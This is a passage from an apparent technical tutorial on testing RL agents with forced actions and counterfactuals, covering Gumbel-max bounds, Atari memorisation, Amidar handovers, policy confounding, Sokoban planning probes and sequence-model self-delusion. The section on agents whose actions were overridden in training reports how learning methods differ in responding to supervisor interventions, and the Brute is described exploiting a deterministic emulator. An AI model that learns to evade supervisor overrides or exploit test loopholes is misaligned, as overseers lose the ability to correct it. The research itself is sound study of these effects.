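The observed run may be less informative about an alternative run the further the two diverge. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for the Gumbel-max model. At each step, they compare the sets of states that the two runs could move to next. If the sets don't overlap, the counterfactual probabilities at that step are the same as the ordinary ones.

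This is because every possible next state has its own bonus, and the observed outcome gives information only about the bonuses of states that could have been reached at that step.

In the grid, this happens almost immediately. The two runs' possible next cells overlap at the first step, when both runs could have stayed in the start cell. After that, one run is on the right and the other is on the left, and they share no possible next cell until they approach the exit. The slips at steps 3 and 8 therefore don't affect the Gumbel-max prediction for the left-hand run, which is about 11.2 steps. That is nearly the same as the average from fresh reruns, so the apparent counterfactual is really an average effect.

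A program that labels slips by step gives an answer of twelve steps to the same question, however far apart the two runs are. The loss of influence therefore comes from the Gumbel-max model and does not occur in every counterfactual. If a tremor shook the whole floor at steps 3 and 8, the Gumbel-max model would not capture it.

Kazemi and colleagues address the problem by searching only alternatives that stay connected to the observed run. Within a set number of steps, an alternative must be able to reach a point where the two runs share a possible next state. They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid with a goal in one corner and a dangerous cell in the middle, using a run that ended in the dangerous cell at step 3. With limits of up to six steps, no alternative was better than the observed run, because every permitted path led back to the dangerous cell. With a limit of seven steps, the goal could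 be reached.

A looser limit allows better alternatives but makes them less specific to the episode. This trade-off is hardest when the first few actions decide the outcome. In the sepsis simulator, changing the early treatments of a patient who died often produced a run far from the observed one, so finding improvements required a loose limit. Forcing a prefix also changes the first actions, so claims about its effect in a single episode will often have the same problem.

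### Bounds that avoid choosing one noise model

An experimenter can report the range of answers across all possible noise models instead of picking one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates this range for every transition.

They treat each possible value of the noise as a complete table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. A noise model then assigns a probability to each table, and these probabilities have to add up to the known transition probabilities. In principle, a computer could search all such models for the smallest and largest counterfactual probability. But the grid, with 20 cells and 4 actions, has 20⁸⁰ tables. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces to a short formula. If the observed outcome had probability p, and the outcome of interest has probability p′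 under the alternative, then without further assumptions

lower bound = max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p)

upper bound = min(1, p′ / p)

In the yard, p is 0.4 for the failure and p′ is 0.8 for success on the left. The lower bound is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.5 and the upper bound is min(1, 2) = 1, the same range as before.

The formula also shows that rare events are the hardest to reason about. When the agent on the slippery floor moves as intended (probability 0.9), a different move at that step would have worked with a probability between 0.89 and 1. When it slips (probability 0.1), that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. We therefore can't be certain from the two slips in the twelve-step run how long the left-hand route would have taken, and it might have been as few as ten steps.

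Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds by adding two assumptions. The first is stability, which they apply only to the transition that actually occurred. The second, *counterfactual monotonicity*, requires the observed outcome to be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily is under the alternative action, and outcomes that could have occurred but did not to be no more likely. In the yard, the observed failure limits the probability of success on the left to at most 0.8, so the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8. Narrowing it to exactly 0.5 would require stability to hold for successful episodes as well.

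Lally and colleagues introduced monotonicity because the Gumbel-max model can give odd results. In their example, two states are equally likely at the observed step and neither occurs, so the observation gives no reason to favour either. Yet the model changes their probabilities under the alternative from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.65. However, monotonicity also excludes the guard, who makes success on the left more likely after a failure on the right. An experimenter who suspects such a hazard should use the wider bounds.

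The bounds are more useful when the environment is less random. In a fairly predictable grid world, their average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a much noisier version, the widths were 0.55 and 0.65, which is too wide to answer most questions about a single step.

Lally and colleagues also looked for the actions with the best guaranteed outcome, whichever noise model is true. In the noisy grid world, the worst-case reward averaged −81 for these actions and −230 for the actions that looked best under the Gumbel-max model. Some advantage is expected, since only the first set was chosen to do well in the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of noise model.

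### When the transition probabilities are uncertain too

These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but an experimenter usually estimates them from a limited number of runs. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the method to estimated probabilities. They put a confidence interval around each probability and take the widest bounds that values inside the intervals allow.

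In the yard, a few hundred runs of each route would give each success rate to within about 0.05. The success rate could then be as low as 0.75 on the left and as high as 0.65 on the right, where the failure rate would be 0.35. Without further assumptions, the lower bound would fall from 0.5 to (0.75 − 0.65) / 0.35, or 0.29, and the upper bound would remain 1.

Lally and colleagues tested the method in the predictable grid world by predicting the reward of a better policy from runs of a worse one. The true reward was 333. The table shows the bounds, averaged over 100 observed runs.

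| Source of the transition probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range from 215 to 148, but it would still be 138 even if we knew the probabilities exactly. That remaining range comes from not knowing the noise model, and more runs of the same kind cannot remove it.

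The same paper searches for the smallest number of changed actions that would guarantee a given expected reward under all the noise models and transition probabilities that the method allows. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number, so someone relying on it may blame one action when changing that action alone might not have been enough. The guarantee holds with 90 percent confidence, requires the experimenter to know which transitions are possible, and depends on stability and monotonicity.

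Lally and colleagues replayed a run in which the agent had ended up in a fire, using an unfavourable noise model. Changing one action so that the agent moved back towards the start avoided the fire in most replays, but none reached the goal. When two changes were allowed, the search instead altered the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60 percent of the replays reached the goal.

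## Testing whether an agent has only learned one route

An agent can earn a high return from its usual starting point and still fail a few steps off its usual path. Ordinary test runs rarely reveal this weakness, because an agent that makes all its own choices seldom leaves that path. Researchers first faced the problem in Atari games, where a program could score well by repeating a memorised list of actions.

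### Memorised games

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and neither did early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, so every game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. Machado and colleagues describe a program, the Brute, that exploited this. It stored every sequence of actions and observations it had tried, followed the best one so far, and occasionally took a random action in search of a better one. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

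The first countermeasure was to begin every test game with a random number of do-nothing actions, so that a single memorised list of actions no longer fits every game. The researchers who introduced DQN, an agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, tested it this way. But waiting makes no difference in some games, such as Freeway, and everything after the opening is still deterministic. According to Machado and colleagues, programs like the Brute still do well under this rule, presumably because they can memorise a separate list for each opening.

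Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced human openings in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). For each of 49 games, they took 100 starting points from a professional player's games and counted only the points the agent scored after taking over. In Amidar, DQN averaged 739.5 points after idle openings and 133.4 after human ones. The human's score fell only from 1,676 to 1,540, so plenty of points were still available. The time limit doesn't explain the drop either, since it was longer for human openings (30 minutes, including the human's part) than for idle ones (five minutes).

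Nair and colleagues also scaled the scores so that random play is 0 and the human is 100. DQN then scored lower after human openings than after idle ones in 43 of the 49 games. The comparison may favour the human, who probably knew these positions well. The paper's new agent, which learned from 100 copies of the game running in parallel, beat DQN in 41 games after human openings and in 31 after idle ones. Nair and colleagues suggest that it may have done better because it had seen many more states.

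Machado and colleagues instead added randomness throughout the game by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. The table shows average scores with and without these repeats.

| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
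| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute clearly depended on being able to repeat a sequence exactly. The table is weaker evidence about DQN, because each score comes from the last 100 episodes of training, under the same setting. The scores show that DQN can learn a good policy when actions sometimes repeat, but not whether a DQN agent trained without repeats would cope if they began after training. A forced-action experiment can answer that kind of question.

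### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues trained variants of DQN on their own version of Amidar, then tested each trained agent by letting it take over after an opening played by a human, by an agent or at random.

They used two measures. One was the total reward from the handover point onwards. The other was the *value estimate error*:

error(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's own estimate of the return from state s, and v(s) is the return it actually gets by following its policy from there. If an agent predicts 40 points and collects 10, the error is 30. Total reward depends partly on how much reward is still available from a state. In Amidar, for example, a line segment earns points only the first time the player covers it, so an agent that takes over later can have fewer points left to collect. The value estimate error accounts for this, because an accurate estimate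 would also be lower when less reward is available.

In ordinary games, the agent's estimates of its return had small errors and were too high about as often as too low. After forced openings, the agent consistently overestimated its return. Across all the experiments, the conditions with the largest overestimates tended to have the lowest rewards.

The agent failed worst in a separate set of tests, in which Witty and colleagues altered the board before play began, for instance by filling in one to four of the 88 line segments or putting the player in a random place. No sequence of actions in the normal game could produce these starting states. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent closer to finishing the level. Episodes were consistently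 shorter on altered boards than after forced openings, and the overestimates were larger.

Results on the altered boards are weak evidence of whether an agent has learned only one route. Witty and colleagues point out that an agent could store a separate value for every state and visit every reachable state in training. Such an agent would pass any forced-action test but learn nothing about states that the game cannot reach. Treating failures on the altered boards as evidence about forced openings would therefore exaggerate how badly the Amidar agents handled unfamiliar but reachable positions.

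An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent, both after human openings and on the altered boards. It did better in every other condition too. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped, but training until scores levelled off made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar states.

### How a habit can replace what the agent needs

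Training can also make an agent stop using information that it once relied on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause *policy confounding*. In their main example, an agent starts in a maze where the colour of a signal, green or purple, indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its position but sees the signal only in the start cell. Its input includes past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

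The habit forms in four steps:

1. Early in training, the agent moves almost at random and can reach either goal after either signal. To predict the reward, it needs both its position and the signal.
2. The agent finds the shortest routes. It goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then along the upper or lower row to the goal.
3. From then on, the upper row always means green and the lower row always means purple. Position alone predicts the reward.
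4. Training continues on these two routes. Nothing in the new data rewards the network for using the old signal, and it gradually stops doing so.

When an agent follows its learned policy, it gets +1 whenever it reaches the green goal. Forcing it there, an intervention written *do*(position = green goal), breaks the link between signal and position, so the agent gets +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

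Suau and colleagues checked that this had happened inside the network. They gave the network the same past observations twice, changing only the recorded signal, and measured the difference in its action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect at the end of the upper row, where the agent has to choose a goal. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000, when the signal mattered only in the start cell. The memoryless agent in the DeepMind report's T-shaped maze also used its position in place of a cue, but it had no alternative, whereas this agent ignored a signal that was still in its input.

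Suau and colleagues tested agents in three small environments. They pushed the agents off their usual paths by changing the environment rather than forcing their actions.

| Environment | What the agent needs to know | What is enough on its usual path | The test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Its position and the signal | Its position | Ice slides it into the other row |
| Key2Door | Its position and whether it has the key, which it cannot see | Its position | It starts near the door without the key |
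| Diversion | Its column and row | Its column | A sign diverts it to the bottom row |

A forced-action version of the Frozen T-Maze would replace the ice with forced moves into the other row, which would serve the same purpose as the push in the T-shaped maze.

The training method made a large difference. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from runs of its current policy. Its return in the test environments rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on a path. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes runs of older policies. When the buffer could hold 100,000 steps, DQN performed optimally in both the training and test environments, long after it had settled on a path. When the buffer could hold only 10,000, DQN's performance in the test environments declined too. A test at one point in training can therefore be misleading, so experimenters should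 repeat it on copies of the agent saved at different stages.

Random actions during training sometimes prevented the habit. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones, its test performance no longer declined in the Frozen T-Maze or Diversion. It still declined in Key2Door, probably because a few random moves rarely bring an agent to the door without the key.

Having a replay buffer did not prevent the Amidar agents from doing badly in unfamiliar states, perhaps because Amidar has far more states than these small mazes. Suau and colleagues built the mazes to illustrate the mechanism and leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

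### A narrow policy or a harder state

A low return after a forced prefix may come from a narrow policy or from a harder state. Let V*(s) be the best possible expected return from state s and V(s) the agent's own. The *gap*, V*(s) − V(s), is what the agent loses by playing less than perfectly. The drop in return between the start and the handover state then has two parts:

V(start) − V(s) = [V*(start) − V*(s)] + [gap(s) − gap(start)]

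The first part is the change in the best possible return, and the second is the change in the gap between that and the agent's own return. In the grid without slips, the agent with the right-hand habit has a return of −10 from the start and −13 from the bottom left corner, a drop of 3. The best possible return is −10 from the start and −7 from the corner, so the corner is 3 better than the start, but the agent's gap there is 6. If the left-hand corridor were blocked, the best possible return from the corner would also be −13, so the agent would have a gap of zero while behaving in exactly the same way.

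In a small environment, a planning algorithm can calculate V* for every state. If the floor is slippery, the same forced actions can lead to different states, so the experimenter should calculate the gap for the state in which the agent took over in each run, then average the gaps. Most environments are too large to calculate V* this way, so the experimenter needs another agent for comparison.

Researchers can compare the agent's score with that of an agent trained to start from the states in question. Witty and colleagues trained such agents for the altered boards but not for the forced openings. For the human openings, however, the agent trained with 50 random actions can provide the comparison. It collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent from the same positions, so the standard agent must have missed at least nearly half of the available reward.

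A test can also compare the agent that takes over with the one that was in control before the handover. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained simulated robots to walk, then let one agent take over partway through a successful run by another that had learned separately. They also let the original agent continue from the same states, to check that these were manageable. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed, usually by falling, when both agents had learned by the same method. The SAC (soft actor-critic) method rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

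| Robot | PPO, original agent | PPO, newcomer | SAC, original agent | SAC, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

On every robot except Ant, the new agents often failed from states where the original agents almost never did. Ant probably differs because its four legs make it hard to knock over. Failure rates varied widely between agents, so testing only one pair could easily give a misleading answer.

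These figures rule out that the states were hopeless, but they may still have been harder for the newcomers. Lan and colleagues saw that each agent held the robot's upper body in its own posture to keep its balance. A newcomer therefore had to change the posture without falling, while the original agent could simply keep it. Lan and colleagues then started some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs. In most settings, this cut SAC's failure rate by more than two thirds without extra training. Much of the original failure therefore came from narrow training rather than the difficulty of the states.

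The agent's value estimates are also evidence, but they are harder to interpret. When SAC agents took over a humanoid from another SAC agent, their average estimate was 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 in states where they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own usual states. Yet the agents that succeeded earned almost as much reward as the original agents, 2,733 against 2,743. An agent's estimate can therefore be low because a state is unfamiliar, even if the agent can handle it well. In Amidar, unfamiliar states instead made the estimates too high.

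An agent can predict its return accurately and still play badly. If the agent with the right-hand habit predicts a return of −13 from the corner and gets −13, its estimate has zero error, even though it could have got −7. In a random environment, the experimenter has to compare the estimate with the average return over many runs.

Even if the state was no harder, the experimenter cannot tell from a low return alone what kind of narrowness caused it, and has to look at the agent's actions. An agent that had memorised a list of moves would continue the list after the handover, whereas the Amidar agents on altered boards mostly stood still. An agent with a habit like the one in the Frozen T-Maze would walk straight to the wrong goal.

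### Agents that were overridden in training

An agent may turn back from an unfamiliar route because somebody overrode its actions there during training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how such overrides affect what an agent learns. They describe an override as a function from the policy and current state to the probability that each action is carried out.

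The effect depends on how the learning method estimates future reward. Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa each keep a value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After an action, they move its value towards the reward R plus the discounted value of the next state:

- Q-learning uses R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses R + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy.
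- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that is carried out, including any override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning eventually learns the values that would be correct without overrides, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa does too, if its policy also comes to choose the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa takes later overrides into account but ignores any override of the action it is about to choose. Evolution strategies, which try many versions of a policy and favour those that get the most reward, take all overrides into account.

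Langlois and Everitt showed the difference in a small grid where the agent can drink whisky on the way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but random actions then replace many of the agent's later actions. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

The same difference could mislead someone running a forced-action experiment. Suppose that during training in the grid, a supervisor replaces three out of four upward moves in the left-hand corridor with a push against the outer wall. Ignoring slips, each move up then takes four steps on average, so the left-hand route takes 19 steps from the corner and the right-hand route takes 13. After training, the supervisor stops intervening, and the experimenter forces each agent to go left for three steps, then hands back control in the corner.

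The agent trained with Q-learning continues up the left-hand side because it learned values for a corridor without a supervisor. The agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies turn back. They seem to have learned only the right-hand route, but they may have learned both and chosen the one that was faster in training.

The result also depends on which action the learning method records. In the whisky experiment, it recorded the action that was carried out. If it had recorded the action the agent chose, it would have treated the override as part of the environment's response, and Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would then have learned to avoid the whisky. The repeated actions in Atari are also treated as part of the environment's response, because they happen inside the environment after the agent has chosen.

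The experimenter should therefore find out when and where overrides occurred in training, and which action the learning method recorded. If the records are missing but training takes little compute, the experimenter can train a second agent by the same method without overrides and give both agents the same forced prefix. If the training is repeated several times and only the agents trained with overrides turn back, the overrides are the likely cause.

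## Testing for planning by making the agent wait

An experimenter can force an agent to stay still at the start of an episode while its network keeps computing, then let it act from the same position. Any lasting change in its behaviour must then come from the extra computation, so these *thinking steps* can be used to test for planning. Researchers have run this test on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game.

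### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A badly placed box can also block a corridor that the player still needs. An agent can make such a mistake in its first few moves and have no way to win for the rest of the episode.

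Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run called a *tick*. The hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and at each tick the numbers for one square can affect those for its neighbours. The researchers trained the network by reward alone, without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. It solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels.

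They also made a set of medium levels by keeping only those that a smaller network failed to solve in ten attempts. They had reset that network's hidden state at every step, so it had no memory. The medium levels are therefore a good place to look for the benefits of computing over several steps, but the gain on ordinary levels is probably smaller.

### What waiting should change

If the network improves its plan as it computes, making it wait before its first move should raise its success rate. The gain should be largest on hard levels, where its first plan is more likely to be wrong.

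A network without memory should gain nothing from waiting, because it computes the same output from the same picture every time. Testing one therefore mainly checks the experimenter's code. A network that has memory but doesn't plan would be a more informative control.

Guez and colleagues replaced up to ten opening actions with an action that had no effect. They tested five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and success improved by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network, whose hidden state was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

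The simpler network had memory too, so memory and extra time are not enough on their own. But it was probably a much weaker player, since a larger network of the same type solved only 74 percent of ordinary levels. It may have had no plan worth improving. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the board-like layout made the difference.

### What stops and what keeps running

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and repeated the test. In what they call a thinking step, the network receives the same observation again and the environment does not execute the action it selects, so the boxes and the player stay where they are. The network still runs all three layers three times and carries its hidden state forward, so six thinking steps give it 18 extra ticks. Its weights do not change, so it isn't learning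 during the wait. Its only input is the board, so it does not receive its unexecuted actions as input.

Without waiting, the network solved 76.6 percent of medium levels. Six thinking steps raised success by 4.7 percent, and success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. A later paper from the same group reports the 4.7 percent gain for ten repeats of the first observation. If the gain is in percentage points, about 1,200 independent runs with the wait and 1,200 without would usually be enough to detect it, and the full set has 50,000 levels.

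As predicted, the levels that the agent solved only after waiting tended to have longer solutions. Waiting helped on average, but it hurt the agent's performance on some levels. In one medium level, waiting led the agent to take a less efficient route. In another level, from an outside collection, the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

The wait mainly seems to prevent hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had not waited. In one example, it blocked one box's path while pushing another into place. After the wait, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for both. Because the researchers selected levels where waiting helped, the four-step figure applies to those levels and not to the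 agent's play in general.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes gets extra computing time without an experimenter forcing it to wait. Early in a level, it may walk in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour *pacing*. They argue that training encouraged it, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1, because it gives the network time to improve its plan.

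If the agent moves in loops to gain time to plan, forcing it to wait first should make the loops unnecessary. Making it wait for six thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the loops in the first five steps of play. Some of the remaining loops may have been accidental.

The researchers also replaced individual loops with waiting. Just as the agent was about to walk a loop of N steps, they held it still for N thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, its path then matched the one it had taken after the loop in the original run for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the ordinary training levels. A loop and a wait leave the board in the same state, so some agreement would be likely even if the extra computation did nothing. The stronger evidence is that the agent moved on after waiting instead of walking the loop, which it had been about to do from the same board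 with less computation.

In another experiment, they trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The networks waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in loops stayed roughly constant, so the waits had mostly replaced loops. If the loops had been simple navigation errors, reducing the penalty for waiting would probably not have made them less frequent.

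A network that already paces when it needs more time will gain less from a forced wait, so a small gain does not mean that the network cannot plan. This may be why the benefit of waiting slowly declined late in training on medium levels but not on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network had become better at judging when to pause on medium levels.

### Longer corridors need longer waits

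Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC and built levels that become unsolvable if the agent makes the obvious first push. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and another target in its entrance. The agent starts next to a second box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target. This scores a point but blocks the corridor. To solve the level, the agent has to push the second box out of the way first.

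The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 (4 in one passage of the paper) | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent needed about one more thinking step for every four squares of corridor. This is stronger evidence of planning than a general rise in success, because how long the agent needs to wait depends on how far ahead the problem lies.

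### Reading the plan during the wait

Success rates show that the first push changed. To examine what happened in the network before it changed, Bush and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make a prediction from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions form a readout of the agent's plan. Probes that received only the board did much worse, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

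Across 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps, the readouts improved over the network's 15 extra ticks. In the longest corridors, the arrows at first showed the agent pushing the nearby box onto the entrance target. A path then grew backwards from the box at the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the planned first push changed, and the agent moved the nearby box aside.

The score for these readouts measures how well they match what the agent does later. It would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan, so it is evidence of a better plan only together with the higher success rate.

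A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues changed the network's internal values in the directions that the probes had found. They used 200 levels with a short and a long way to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally took the short way. When the researchers changed the last layer to mark the short way as unused and the start of the long way as planned, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size produced the same results in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. The probes therefore pick up something that guides the agent's actions.

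Only readouts taken during the wait can distinguish a network that refines its plan over time from one that recomputes the same plan at each step. A readable plan doesn't show that a network is refining it, because Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence and could read its future box moves about as well as the DRC's. That network built its plan layer by layer within a single step, and the plan did not improve over later steps because the network started afresh each time.

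### Start-up, refinement or search

The simplest alternative to the planning explanation is that the hidden state needs a few steps to start up. At the beginning of an episode it contains nothing about the level, and the network may play badly until its internal values reach their usual range. This would explain why a few thinking steps are enough and why most loops come early. It does not explain why longer corridors need longer waits, because the start-up should take the same time in any corridor.

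Start-up also doesn't explain how plans change later. In some of their levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route after the agent's first step. Over the next few steps, the readouts changed to a route around the wall. These few illustrated examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does.

An experimenter could test the start-up account more directly by making the agent wait in front of an empty board before switching to the real level. This wait should help as much as waiting in front of the real level if the network only needs to start up, but little or not at all if it needs time to plan.

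The harder question is whether the network refines one plan or searches among several. Both accounts predict that waiting helps and that longer corridors need more time, so waiting alone cannot distinguish them. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for signs of this and found none:

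- They could predict the network's estimate of its total future reward from its internal values, but found no separate values for competing plans.
- The number of thinking steps that a level needed had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

They conclude with low confidence that the network does not search. That level of confidence seems right, because the network could store the values of plans in a form that a linear probe misses, or search in a different way from A*. They also saw plans change. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. It may have chosen between two stored plans or replaced one plan with another.

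Bush and colleagues think the process more closely resembles search. In their readouts, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and the network dropped routes that proved impossible. When two boxes were heading for the same target, it redirected one of them. These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and the researchers inferred that the network evaluates plans from how the arrows in the readouts changed.

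*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the mechanism inside the network from the 2024 study and found that individual parts of its hidden state, called channels, store directions. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of paths. When the researchers erased what these 59 carried over from earlier steps, success fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

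The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles put negative values on a path. These values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Where two pieces of path conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The slow growth of paths would also explain the corridor results, although those came from a separately trained network.

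This mechanism lies between the two accounts. The network does more than refine a single plan, because several pieces of path exist at once and compete. But they compete by signal strength, and the researchers do not describe the network predicting and comparing the outcomes of complete plans. Whether this counts as search depends on whether a stronger signal counts as a better evaluation. The evidence that the plan improves during the wait is much stronger than the evidence for either account.

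### If the world moves during the wait

In Sokoban nothing moves unless the player does, so waiting leaves the board unchanged. In a game with moving enemies, an agent that waits also loses time, faces a different situation at the handover point, and learns how the enemies move. Even a memoryless agent may then do better or worse after waiting, for example because an enemy has walked away. The experimenter needs several branches to separate these effects.

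| Branch | The world | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate start | Does not move before the agent acts | Does no extra computing |
| Frozen wait | Stops for k steps | Computes k times on the same picture |
| Live wait | Moves for k steps | Computes on each new picture |
| Late start | Moves for k steps | Is switched off until the agent acts |
| Late start with frozen wait | Moves for k steps, then stops | Is switched off, then computes k times on the last picture |

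Compared with an immediate start, a frozen wait isolates the value of extra computation, while a late start shows the effect of the lost time and the changed situation. With shared noise, the agent takes control in the same situation after a live wait as after a late start, so a memoryless network should again do equally well in both. If a network with memory does better after the live wait, it has gained from computing, watching the enemies, or both. The last branch can help separate these because it allows as much extra computation as the live wait but no view of the enemies' earlier moves.

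Freezing a game can also give the network an input that was rare in training. In MiniPacman, another game that Guez and colleagues used, each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at every step. A ghost stays put for three steps in a row about once in 8,000 times, so the network may respond to a frozen picture as if the ghosts had stopped permanently. A live wait avoids this problem, but the plan may be out of date by the time the agent can act, and the DRC does not always switch to a better option. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the readouts switched to the new route in three of the five levels they illustrated and kept the old one in the other two.

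## Agents that read their own past actions

The Sokoban network receives only the board, so its input contains no record that an experimenter forced it to stay still. A language model agent receives a transcript of everything so far, including its own earlier actions. A forced action stays in that transcript for the rest of the episode, and the model may use it as evidence about the situation or about itself.

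Such an agent is a *sequence model*, which learns to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Much of its training text records what people did, and people usually act for reasons, so an action in that text is a clue to what the person knew. A forced action looks the same in the transcript but may have had no such reason.

### What a forced choice of door implies

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right of two doors. Experts know where it is and choose the correct door 90 percent of the time. A model learns to imitate them from records that show their choices but not what they knew. The experimenter, who doesn't know where the prize is, then forces the model to choose the left door. If the model treats this as an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

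P(prize left | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But the experimenter would have forced the left door with the same probability q wherever the prize was, so the choice says nothing about the prize:

P(prize left | do(left)) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × q) = 0.5

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of mistake a *self-delusion*. The expert in their example is always right, so the mistaken belief is 1 instead of 0.9. Even without an experimenter, a model that picks a door at random because it doesn't know where the prize is can then take its own choice as a sign that the prize is there.

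The value 0.5 is correct only because the experimenter knew no more than the model. If the forced action came from a person who had seen the prize, it would be evidence, and 0.9 would be correct. The same applies to human openings in games, which may reflect knowledge the agent lacks.

An experimenter can test for the mistake by forcing the model to announce the left door and then letting it choose again before any door opens. The announcement changes nothing in the world, so a model that treats it as forced will pick each door half the time. If the model instead treats the announcement as an expert's choice, it will pick left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This calculation assumes that an expert's repeated choices are independent given the prize's location.

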